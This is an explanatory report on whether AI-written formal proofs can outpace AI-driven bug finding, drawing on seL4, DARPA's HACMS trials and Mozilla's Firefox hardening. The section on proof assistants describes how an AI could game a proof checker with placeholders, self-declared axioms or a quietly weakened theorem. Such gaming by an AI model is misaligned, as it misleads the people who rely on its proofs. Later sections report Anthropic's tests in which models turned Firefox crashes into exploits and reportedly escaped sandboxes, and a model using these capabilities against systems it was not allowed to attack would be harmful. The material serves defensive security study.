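# Can AI-driven software verification outpace AI-driven vulnerability discovery?

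## Finding, exploiting, patching and proving software

Software verification means showing that a program behaves as its makers intend. Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws that would let an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as give up a password file or run the attacker's own commands. Programmers, security researchers and criminals have hunted for such flaws for decades, mostly by reading code and running it on odd inputs. Far fewer people have tried to prove that a program has none, because the work took specialists years. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

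Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, have made both software verification and vulnerability discovery easier. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports proofs that its Claude models wrote for 123 open-source libraries, and argues that AI now finds and exploits flaws so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. Anthropic sells the models that would write the proofs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Whether proofs can arrive ahead of attacks depends on how four activities interact: finding a flaw, exploiting it, patching it, and ruling it out in advance.

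### From flaw to attack to patch

Suppose a chat program has a short function that stores each incoming message in a buffer, a stretch of memory with a fixed size, here 64 bytes. The function writes an 8-byte time stamp at the front and the message after it, so messages of up to 56 bytes fit. Messages can arrive with any length n from 0 to 65,535, and the function checks n before it copies anything:

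    total = n + 8
    if total > 64, refuse the message
    otherwise copy all n bytes into the buffer, after the time stamp

The check looks right but fails for very long messages, because the programmer has put `total` in a 16-bit variable, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535 and then rolls over to zero. A message of 57 bytes gives 65, and the function correctly refuses it. A message of 65,528 bytes gives 65,536, which the variable stores as 0. Since 0 is not greater than 64, the function accepts the message and copies 65,528 bytes into room for 56. Every length from 65,528 to 65,535 gets through this way, and the bytes that do not fit overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. This kind of bug is common. In *Cyber Defence*, an article for New York Times readers, Metz explains what a software bug is with the example of an application that writes too much into memory and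 corrupts other data.

Whoever finds the flaw, whether a programmer on the project or an attacker, at first knows only that certain message lengths break the program. A message made of 65,528 copies of the letter A would probably just crash it. An exploit is a working input or program that turns the flaw into an attack. Its author works out what lies beyond the buffer, perhaps the address from which the program will continue once the function ends, and writes the message so that it replaces those bytes with an address the attacker has chosen. A crash is far enough from a working exploit that Anthropic, in testing its models on open-source projects, grades the crashes they produce on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that exploits for programs in low-level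 languages such as C have to get past protections that appear nowhere in the vulnerable code, such as the random shuffling of memory addresses.

Defenders build exploits too, since running one against the patched program is a way to test the patch. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. CSET warns of a common mistake it calls patching the exploit. If the attack on the chat program used a message of 65,528 bytes, a hasty programmer might refuse messages of exactly that length, but the attack would still work with the other seven lengths. A sound patch removes the cause, here by comparing n directly with 56, so that the program does no addition that could roll over.

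After a patch is released, users still have to install it. CSET observes that getting fixes onto production systems and devices sounds easy but is difficult in practice. The delay is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw that unpatched systems still have.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input the proof covers. It can be done before a flaw is there for anyone to find, exploit or patch in released software. A programmer who tries to prove the chat function safe before release will run into the rollover before any user has the program. A proof attempt on code already in use may still expose the flaw, but developers must then write a patch and wait for users to install it.

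### What a reviewer, a fuzzer and a proof reveal

The line that compares `total` with 64 is correct arithmetic, but the mistake is in the declaration of `total`, perhaps many lines earlier, so a tired code reviewer may well miss it. A reviewer who has seen the pattern before will ask how large n can get. If CSET is right that most vulnerabilities discovered each year are variants of known patterns, AI reviewers should do well here, because integer rollover is one of the oldest. Still, a review that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs.

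Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A short piece of code, the harness, passes each generated message to the function. Eight of the 65,536 possible lengths are bad, so a fuzzer that picked lengths evenly at random would need about 8,000 tries on average, which takes little time. But many fuzzers limit the size of their inputs to save time. With a limit of 4,096 bytes, this one could run for a year without producing a message long enough to trigger the rollover, and the lack of crashes would be no evidence about the lengths it skipped. The software consultancy Thoughtworks contrasts testing, which examines selected scenarios, with formal verification, which establishes whether a property holds across all behaviours within a defined model.

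A proof needs a specification first, the precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. For the corrected function it could read as follows. For every n from 0 to 65,535 the function finishes, and:

- if n is at most 56, it reports success, and the n bytes of the message stand in the buffer, in order, directly after the time stamp;
- if n is greater than 56, it reports a refusal and leaves the buffer as it was;
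- in neither case does any memory outside the buffer change.

Proving the last clause for the original function requires showing that every accepted length satisfies n + 8 ≤ 64. The faulty check establishes only that the remainder of n + 8 after division by 65,536 is at most 64. It accepts n = 65,528, for which the remainder is 0 but n + 8 is 65,536, so no valid proof exists. The corrected check ensures that n ≤ 56, so n + 8 ≤ 64 for every accepted length, including those nobody would have thought to test.

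### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are programs that check proofs written by people or AI systems. In Lean, a proof becomes an expression that records every logical step, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step is valid. For the chat function, the proof might start from n ≤ 56, apply a library theorem that adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality, obtain n + 8 ≤ 56 + 8, and compute the right-hand side as 64. If an AI writes that 56 + 8 is 63, or cites a theorem that does not apply, the kernel rejects the proof.

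This division of labour is why an AI's unreliability does so little harm here. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, "untrusted search". A model may make ten thousand attempts, and the bad ones waste only computing time. *Automation and Validation* (2025) concedes that the checker could itself have a bug, though hundreds of PhD-years of work have gone into Rocq. Lean has a further safeguard, which the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The article's example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 after finding it with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines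 of Lean, too long for any human to read, but the non-profit that develops Lean declared full confidence in it a day later, based on the checker.

An AI might still cheat even if the kernel rejects every false step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. A proof can contain a placeholder instead of an argument, or rely on an axiom that its author simply declared. A Lean command that lists a theorem's axioms exposes both. A subtler trick is to change the statement. An AI asked to prove that every length the faulty function accepts is safe might prove it only for accepted lengths below 1,000, which is true but useless. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays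 it through one or more checkers and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file.

Even with these checks, some assumptions remain. The logic has to be sound, comparator and its isolated environment have to work, no single bug may affect all the checkers used, and the theorem in the trusted file has to mean what its author thinks it means. Proofs about existing software need one more assumption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that such a proof is usually about a mathematical representation of the code, which could differ from what the compiler and hardware actually do. All the assumptions a proof depends on are together called its trusted base.

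### Why a failed proof is ambiguous

Once the kernel accepts a proof, the code is known to meet its specification, assuming the trusted base is correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that a proof attempt may fail because of the code, an overly strict specification or the proof approach, and that error messages often do not reveal which.

All three can arise with the chat function. The code may be wrong, as the original is. The specification may be stricter than necessary: if the network software that calls the function never passes on more than 1,500 bytes, the rollover cannot happen in this program, and the specification need not cover lengths up to 65,535. Adding the assumption that n is at most 1,500 makes the original function provable, and the proof holds until somebody reuses the function in a program without that limit. Or the code and the specification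 may both be fine, and the prover has failed to find a proof.

A prover can fail to find a proof even for code that has already been proved. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), chief product officer at AdaCore, which makes verification tools, describes code for copying buffers securely that he had proved seven years earlier. He writes that the code is still correct but no longer passes the newest version of the prover, whose search heuristics have changed. He expected the repair to take several days of raising time limits and adding hints for the prover, and gave the job to an AI agent.

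The quickest way to resolve the ambiguity is to find a concrete bad input, and the step where the proof gets stuck is a good place to look. Someone stuck on the original chat function would soon try n = 65,528 and see the program fail. If nobody finds a bad input, the question stays open, and a better tool could not always settle it. CSET cites results in computer science, including Rice's theorem, showing that no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs. People have proved particular programs correct, but no tool can return either a proof or a bug for every program. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but as CSET says, the absence of one is not a mathematical proof of security.

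### Crash freedom and functional correctness

A proof's value also depends on the property it establishes. Crash freedom means that no input covered by the proof triggers a memory error or fails an assertion, a check that programmers add to stop the program when something has gone wrong. Anthropic's 123 libraries have proofs of roughly this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Proving it requires almost no knowledge of what the program is for, so much the same statement works for a chat program and an image decoder. Crash freedom also rules out many vulnerabilities. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which is probably too sweeping, since the best-known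 counts behind that figure come from Microsoft and from Google's Chrome browser, whose code is largely C and C++.

But a chat function that refuses every message never crashes, and neither does one that stores every message backwards. Functional correctness is the stronger property that the program computes exactly what its specification requires, which for the chat function means all three clauses. Violations that cause no crash are called logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Automated tools struggle to find them because nothing visibly breaks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 21 old logic bugs, AI-assisted fuzzing found none when the model had to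 infer the rule itself. When the researchers supplied the rule, the model found all 21 by attempting informal correctness proofs, which no proof assistant checks. This made the task easier, because the researchers could state the right rule only by knowing which bug they were after. Still, the results suggest that most of the difficulty was in knowing what the code should do.

Even a full specification can leave something out. The three clauses above do not cover the part of the buffer that a short message leaves untouched. If a 10-byte message follows a 56-byte one, 46 bytes of the earlier message remain. If another function later sends the whole buffer over the network, a stranger receives those bytes, even though the chat function meets its specification. Thoughtworks makes the same point about verification in general, and Metz adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that goes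 wrong once people use an application.

### Three ways to be ahead

Whether AI-driven verification can outpace AI-driven discovery is therefore three questions, which can have different answers: which skill improves faster, which covers more of the software in use, and which reaches users first.

Skill is the easiest to measure, because researchers can give AI systems flawed programs to attack and specifications to satisfy, and compare scores over time.

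Bug-finding can cover more software than proof can. A reviewer needs only the code and a fuzzer needs a harness, while a proof needs a specification and a mathematical account of the programming language. Some languages have no complete account. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which is still common in finance and government and has many vendor dialects, each of which would need its own account. Attackers can meanwhile target the parts of a system that have not been proved.

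Getting a fix to users takes longer still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that repairs lag far behind discoveries in one large AI bug-finding programme. Proved code can take even longer than a patch to reach users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but most of the world kept using OpenSSL, which is unverified. This is partly because programmers switching to miTLS would have to rewrite their applications to call a different set of functions. Even if an AI could one day prove the corrected chat function safe in under a minute, a phone that no longer receives updates would still accept messages of 65,528 bytes.

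## DARPA's helicopter and the seL4 kernel: why a finished proof favours the defender

Years before AI systems could write proofs about software, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid professional hackers to attack aircraft whose most critical code came with proofs. This was part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017. The outcome lends some support to the claim that once a defender has finished a proof, no amount of extra effort will let an attacker succeed.

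### What the hired attackers reached

HACMS worked with pairs of vehicles. The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter, which researchers could experiment on, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code (*The HACMS program*, 2017). They concentrated on remote attacks because one can hit many vehicles at once, and they assumed the hardware was correct.

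A Red Team of penetration testers first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles. While the quadcopter was in flight, they made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the machine themselves. They compromised the helicopter within an hour. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018), Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who built the secured versions, attribute these breaches to configuration and memory faults in third-party components.

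The builders then replaced the quadcopter's software piece by piece. They rewrote much of it in Ivory, a programming language from the company Galois that rules out most memory errors by design. The first version they handed over had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had proved that it was memory safe, that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually take effect on the motors. The Red Team had six weeks and all the source code but did not get in.

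For the next round the builders deliberately left a weak part in the system, since few owners can replace all the software on a vehicle. The quadcopter's mission computer, which talks to the ground station, now also ran Linux with an unverified camera application. The seL4 kernel kept Linux in one partition and the critical code in another. DARPA gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already broken in. In six weeks they wrecked the camera application but got no further. In February 2017 Boeing flew the helicopter near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

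DARPA's case study *HACMS* reports that nobody has yet hacked the system. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved. It credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, then lists what was still wrong. One aircraft could leave its geofence, the area it was supposed to stay inside. A ground vehicle could be made to crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. The radio links had weaknesses, many of which the programme had declared out of scope, and some users of the tools believed they were getting guarantees that the tools did not provide. In the proved components of the final vehicles, however, the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation. The problems it found came from what the theorems left out or misstated.

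Six weeks of failed attacks by a human team would be weak evidence that AI attackers, which can search for much longer, would also fail. That conclusion has to rest on the theorems, and the trial was mainly useful for checking the assumptions behind them.

### What the seL4 theorem covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undo every protection elsewhere. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It provides little more than separate memory spaces, threads, message passing and a system of permissions, and even device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs.

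*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on general tools and libraries, and the team thought a similar proof for a new kernel would take six. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says on its *Proof Statistics* page that the 200,000 lines of proof would make a stack about half a metre high if printed.

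The theorem relates three descriptions of the kernel. At the top is an abstract specification of what each kernel call does, without the details of how. Below it is a detailed design, and at the bottom is the C code. One description refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. The team proved that the C code refines the design and the design refines the specification, so

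    behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel may do anything to the memory they can reach and may make any call with any arguments. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs without anyone having to list their attacks. It implies that no call can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overrun one of its buffers.

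Much of the work went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every kernel call. One of them is that every reference the kernel might follow points to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this invariant by leaving behind a stale reference to memory that an attacker might then fill with their own data. So the team had to show that no usable reference survives a deletion, which required further invariants about how the kernel records permissions. They ended up with more than 150 invariants, and a change to any part of the kernel could break any of them.

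This establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires. Proving that it also isolates the programs running on it from one another took separate proofs, which the team added later.

### The argument for defence dominance

A contest is defence-dominant when extra spending by attackers gains them little or nothing against a defender who has done the work. To see why a proof might bring this about, start with a defender who only searches for flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 of them: 900 easy ones, each with a 50% chance of turning up in a month of searching, and 100 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. After ten months the defender has found and fixed about 909. An attacker who now searches just as well for one month can expect to find 1.3 of the remaining flaws, and one who buys ten months' worth of searching can expect nine or ten. In general, if flaw i turns up in a month with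 probability pᵢ, and the defender has searched for D months, an attacker who searches for A months expects to find

    the sum over all flaws i of (1 − pᵢ)^D × (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^A)

A larger D makes this smaller but never zero, and a larger A always makes it bigger. Real searches are messier because fixes introduce new flaws, and attackers who use the same tools as the defender tend to find flaws the defender has already fixed. But as long as some flaws are hard to find, an attacker with more resources does better, and may need only one usable flaw.

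Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of proof, because nobody had searched hard for bugs, and a current AI system would surely have found more than 16.

If the defender proves that no input can cause a memory error, the sum has no terms for memory errors, and the attacker can expect to find none however long he searches. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, offer a direct test of this. John Regehr and his colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that runs random programs through compilers, and by 2011 it had exposed 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does. But as Fisher and colleagues recount, those bugs were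 in a part that its author had not yet proved and in the model of the hardware. Regehr's team got every other compiler they tested to generate wrong code, but about six CPU-years of trying produced no such error in CompCert's proved middle stages.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one team's proof protects everyone who runs the same code. Even if attackers all over the world pooled their computers against that code, they would find none of the flaws the proof rules out. The defender's cost therefore stays fixed however much attackers spend looking for those flaws.

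For decades, the obstacle was the high upfront cost of writing a proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of code. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of bugs. Kleppmann expects AI to reverse this, and can imagine the whole process running without a human expert within a few years.

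Kleppmann writes about software quality in general. Galois, the company behind Ivory, makes the case for security, and because it sells verification, it gains if readers agree. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, written in 2026 after Mozilla used AI to fix hundreds of bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, presents that success as a reason for alarm, since attackers can use the same models. Galois argues that defenders lose a race to find bugs because they have to find every bug, while attackers need only one. It calls a proof "the last patch you need". Galois applies this to critical components such as memory isolation and access control, and to whole classes of vulnerability, but does not claim that a proof would remove every flaw.

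### Where the premises hold

The argument depends on a finished proof, but it is hard to say when a kernel's proof is finished. In 2009 the seL4 proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out 1,200 lines of start-up code. Later proofs were completed separately for each type of processor. The proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets on 64-bit Arm chips, now standard in phones, was still unfinished when Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, wrote that he expected it by the middle of the year. The seL4 Foundation has since announced its completion. According to Sillitoe's slides, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026), the start-up code was still unproved in July 2026 and the proof for several processor cores was still in progress. June Andronick, one of the original verifiers, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading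 seL4 does not mean having a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified configuration may still fail to enforce isolation.

The helicopter may itself be an example. Cofer and colleagues describe its original mission computer as using an x86 processor, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the seL4 developers' account of the flight, lists current proofs only for Arm processors. Unless Boeing had changed the processor, no theorem strictly covered the kernel that the attackers faced in February 2017, because the proofs applied to different hardware. The proof work still gave some assurance, since the design was the same and most of the code probably was too.

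A proof cannot remove the risk that the specification is wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily. That is a good answer for a kernel but a weaker one for a geofence. Fisher and colleagues report that the Little Bird's geofencing software had a proof of functional correctness, and Draper Laboratory, without naming the aircraft, blames the geofence violation on a specification that did not match what people wanted. The HACMS requirements also treated every command from an authorised operator as legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft, so someone who stole an operator's credentials could crash it without contradicting any theorem. Kleppmann himself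 expects the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, though he thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

The trusted base can shrink as the work goes on. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, which Heiser considers unlikely for GCC, the compiler the team uses, because it has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team later built a tool that proves, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C, which removes the need to trust the compiler there. Other assumptions are harder to remove. The time a program needs to read its own memory depends partly on what the previous program left in the processor's cache, a small fast memory that they share, and a patient attacker can work out secrets from the differences. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets does not cover such timing leaks, and Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks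 to Time Protection verification for seL4*, was still working towards a proof that would. Extra computing does help an attacker exploit these leaks, because more measurements give a clearer signal. The defender's advantage therefore holds only for particular properties, and a well-funded attacker will target the others.

Developers have to do more proof work for each version that changes something important, but copies of a proved version need none. Klein and colleagues recorded how long such changes took. A new kernel call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and memory management for Arm took several months to build and then one and a half to two person-years to prove, about a third of all the verification time they had spent up to then. The proof files grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015,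 and had passed a million by 2022 (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*), partly because the team was proving more properties on more processors. Proof still suits a kernel, which changes slowly and has many users, much better than it suits a program like Bun, a JavaScript tool that AI rewrote in days.

### Confining the code that nobody has proved

A more basic worry is that real systems always contain unproved code, and attackers will target it. The helicopter's camera, for example, ran on Linux, which has been far too large for any human team to verify completely. But a small proved kernel can limit how far an attacker gets after breaking into another part of the system.

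In seL4, every permission is a capability, a record held by the kernel that names an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what the capability's holder may do with it. A program can use only what its capabilities allow, and it cannot forge new ones. On the quadcopter, the Linux partition had its own memory, the camera, the Wi-Fi link and one channel to a small cryptographic component. That component held the keys, and commands could reach the flight computer only through it.

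An attacker with full control of Linux can try to overwrite the cryptographic component's memory, but the processor checks each access against tables that only the kernel can change, and those tables don't give Linux access to that memory. He can ask the kernel for more permissions, but a later proof, of a property called authority confinement, guarantees that no sequence of calls will give a component more than the original policy allows. He can send the kernel malformed requests to try to hijack it, but the 2009 theorem covers every possible request. He can also send false data down the channel he is allowed to use. The kernel doesn't prevent that, so the component at the other end has to check what it receives.

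This reduces how much code has to be correct. The helicopter's network component was unproven C, but it handled only encrypted traffic, so an attacker who took it over could corrupt or drop messages without being able to forge a command. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that also had no proof, which the builders accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Neither gap let an attacker command the aircraft, provided that the kernel and the cryptographic component worked correctly.

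Owners can also apply the method to systems they already have. Boeing's engineers, few of whom were specialists in proof, started with 87,000 lines of C++ on the mission computer. They first moved all of it, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. They then split the software into partitions with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most exposed parts as small components that didn't need Linux.

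Confinement works best when the thing worth protecting and the code likely to fail can go in separate compartments. A helicopter's flight controls can be separated quite easily from the software that processes its camera images. In a mail program, the code that reads a hostile attachment often has access to the user's other messages, so an attacker who takes over that code can access them without escaping its compartment. The seL4 developers acknowledge that the benefit shrinks when security depends on too many large components. Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor with proofs for only some of its parts, is an example.

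Their own chain of proof also has gaps. The step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle was an informal argument, and the proof about the program that hands out the first capabilities covered a model of that program, not its actual code. Some devices can also write directly to memory without going through the tables that the kernel controls, unless a separate piece of hardware restricts them. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel yet takes that hardware into account. If an unproved driver controls such a device, the driver's isolation still depends partly on unproved code.

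## Firefox: can defenders find every bug before attackers do?

The seL4 team could prove its kernel correct because it had kept the kernel small. A web browser is much harder to prove correct. Firefox contains decades of C++ code that processes whatever a website sends, and its maker, Mozilla, says it cannot stop everything to rewrite that code. Mozilla runs each website in its own process inside a sandbox, which limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer, but the sandbox has flaws too. So in 2026 Mozilla used AI models to search the browser's code and fixed what they found. Mozilla's post *The zero-days are numbered* announced the main results and argued that defenders would soon be able to find every flaw.

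### What the searches turned up

In February, researchers from Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files. The scan produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, and 22 of them were security flaws. Anthropic noted that Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

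Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it did not release to the public. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May, lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. If Anthropic's "almost a fifth" is right, Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws in all of 2025, less than half as many as in this one release.

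Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, against 20 to 30 in a normal month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41. Besides the 271 found with Mythos Preview, Mozilla found another 111 itself, roughly a third of them also with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. In one, which closely resembled the rollover in the chat function, a web page could overflow a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table. Fuzzers had missed it for years.

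Mozilla had tried AI code review with older models but gave up on using it widely because so many of the reports were wrong. The new system made the model write and run a test case demonstrating each suspected flaw, so Mozilla could discard reports that nobody could reproduce. It ran many copies of the model at once, each examining one file. People still sorted the reports, wrote and reviewed the fixes, and managed the releases, and over 100 people contributed code.

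Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary browsing can trigger, and it judges them mostly by the kind of memory error that a test case produces. It assumes that a patient enough attacker could exploit any of them, and generally doesn't build exploits to check, because the time is better spent on finding and fixing more flaws. A high rating therefore does not mean that an attacker could actually use the flaw. In most cases an attacker would also need several flaws, at least one to take over the process that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox.

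### The exploit test

Anthropic tested separately whether its models could turn Firefox flaws into attacks. The test used 50 crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Each model had five attempts per crash, or 250 trials per model. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, a model succeeded if it wrote a program that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript cannot normally do.

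*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials, or 72%, and gained partial control of the engine in 29 more, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. Anthropic released the two models within a few months of each other, so this is a very large jump, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The model started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test environment left out the browser's sandbox and its other layers of protection. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself, and nobody had independently replicated it by September, when Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* described these conditions.

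*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, also reports that the 181 successes came from only four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Five attempts at each of four crashes would make only 20 trials, so the model must often have switched from its starting crash to a more promising one. Fixing those four flaws would have stopped every exploit it produced, though it might then have built others from the remaining 46.

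The missing sandbox matters less than it first seems. Carlini and colleagues report that in other work Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They withheld the details and the browser's name because the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could not check the claim.

### Why the supply of bugs might run out

Mozilla argues that attackers have long had an advantage. Few experts can find the flaws that fuzzers miss, and a browser maker cannot have them read all its code, but an attacker can pay one to spend months looking for a single flaw. Mozilla therefore never expected to eliminate exploits, and instead tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them.

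Mozilla thinks AI models change this because they can now read every file the way an expert would. It says it has found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, and that the model found nothing a top human researcher could not have found. Mozilla doubts some people's prediction that future models will discover kinds of flaw nobody has thought of, since people designed Firefox in modules that other people could reason about. If the flaws are finite and all of familiar kinds, a defender who searches everything before attackers get the same tools could find them all without writing any specifications.

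The argument does, however, require defenders to finish, or nearly finish. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker who searches for a while has a chance p of finding any given one. If defenders have removed all but r of them, and the finds are independent, then

    chance that the attacker finds at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^r

If p is 0.2, the attacker would find about 20 of the original 100 bugs. After defenders remove 90, the attacker would find two on average, but would still have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If defenders remove 99, that chance falls to 20%. The first 90 fixes therefore lower the attacker's chance of finding a bug by only about 11 percentage points, while the next nine lower it by 69.

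| Exploitable flaws left | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The value of p may be closer to 5% for an attacker who uses the same model as the defender, and 50% for one with a better model. The chance that someone finds the last flaw also rises with the number of attackers. If five search independently, each with a p of 20%, the chance that at least one finds it is 67%.

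Layered defences make a browser harder to attack. Suppose that of ten remaining flaws, five let an attacker take over the process that displays the page and the other five let him escape the sandbox. He needs one of each, so his chance of success is 45%, compared with 89% if any single flaw were enough. This is one reason why fixing 90% of a browser's flaws is worth more than the simple formula suggests.

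### How to tell when a program is running out

There are two ways to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. One is to repeat the same search and see whether it finds fewer. If a first pass finds 60 flaws, the developers fix them, and a second pass with the same model and budget finds 24, then each pass seems to find about 60% of the flaws present. The original total was then about 60² ÷ (60 − 24) = 100, and 16 are left. If the second pass finds 58 instead, many more flaws remain.

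The other way is to have two searchers examine the same version independently and compare their lists. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second searcher has found half of the first one's flaws. It has probably found about half of all the flaws, which again puts the total at 100. If only five appear on both lists, the same reasoning gives 600. Both methods tend to underestimate the total, because easy flaws turn up early and on both lists, while hard ones may not turn up at all.

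Firefox does not yet show either sign clearly. The number of bugs found rose from 22 to 271 between February and April, but the model changed in between, so the increase is weak evidence of how many bugs remained. Later numbers are also hard to compare because Mozilla used to group many of the memory errors it found itself under one entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and now publishes a separate entry for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

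A rough comparison is still possible because Mozilla published the sizes of the three groups of bugs in Firefox 150: 154, 55 and 107, or 316 in total. Firefox 159, released on 27 October with one entry per bug, fixed 167 (Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*). That is about half as many, but it came out only two weeks after Firefox 158, which fixed 77 according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Together, the two October releases fixed at least 244 bugs, well below April's 423 but about ten times the monthly figure for 2025. Discoveries may be falling, but without knowing how much Mozilla and others searched each month, we can't tell whether fewer flaws remain or people looked less.

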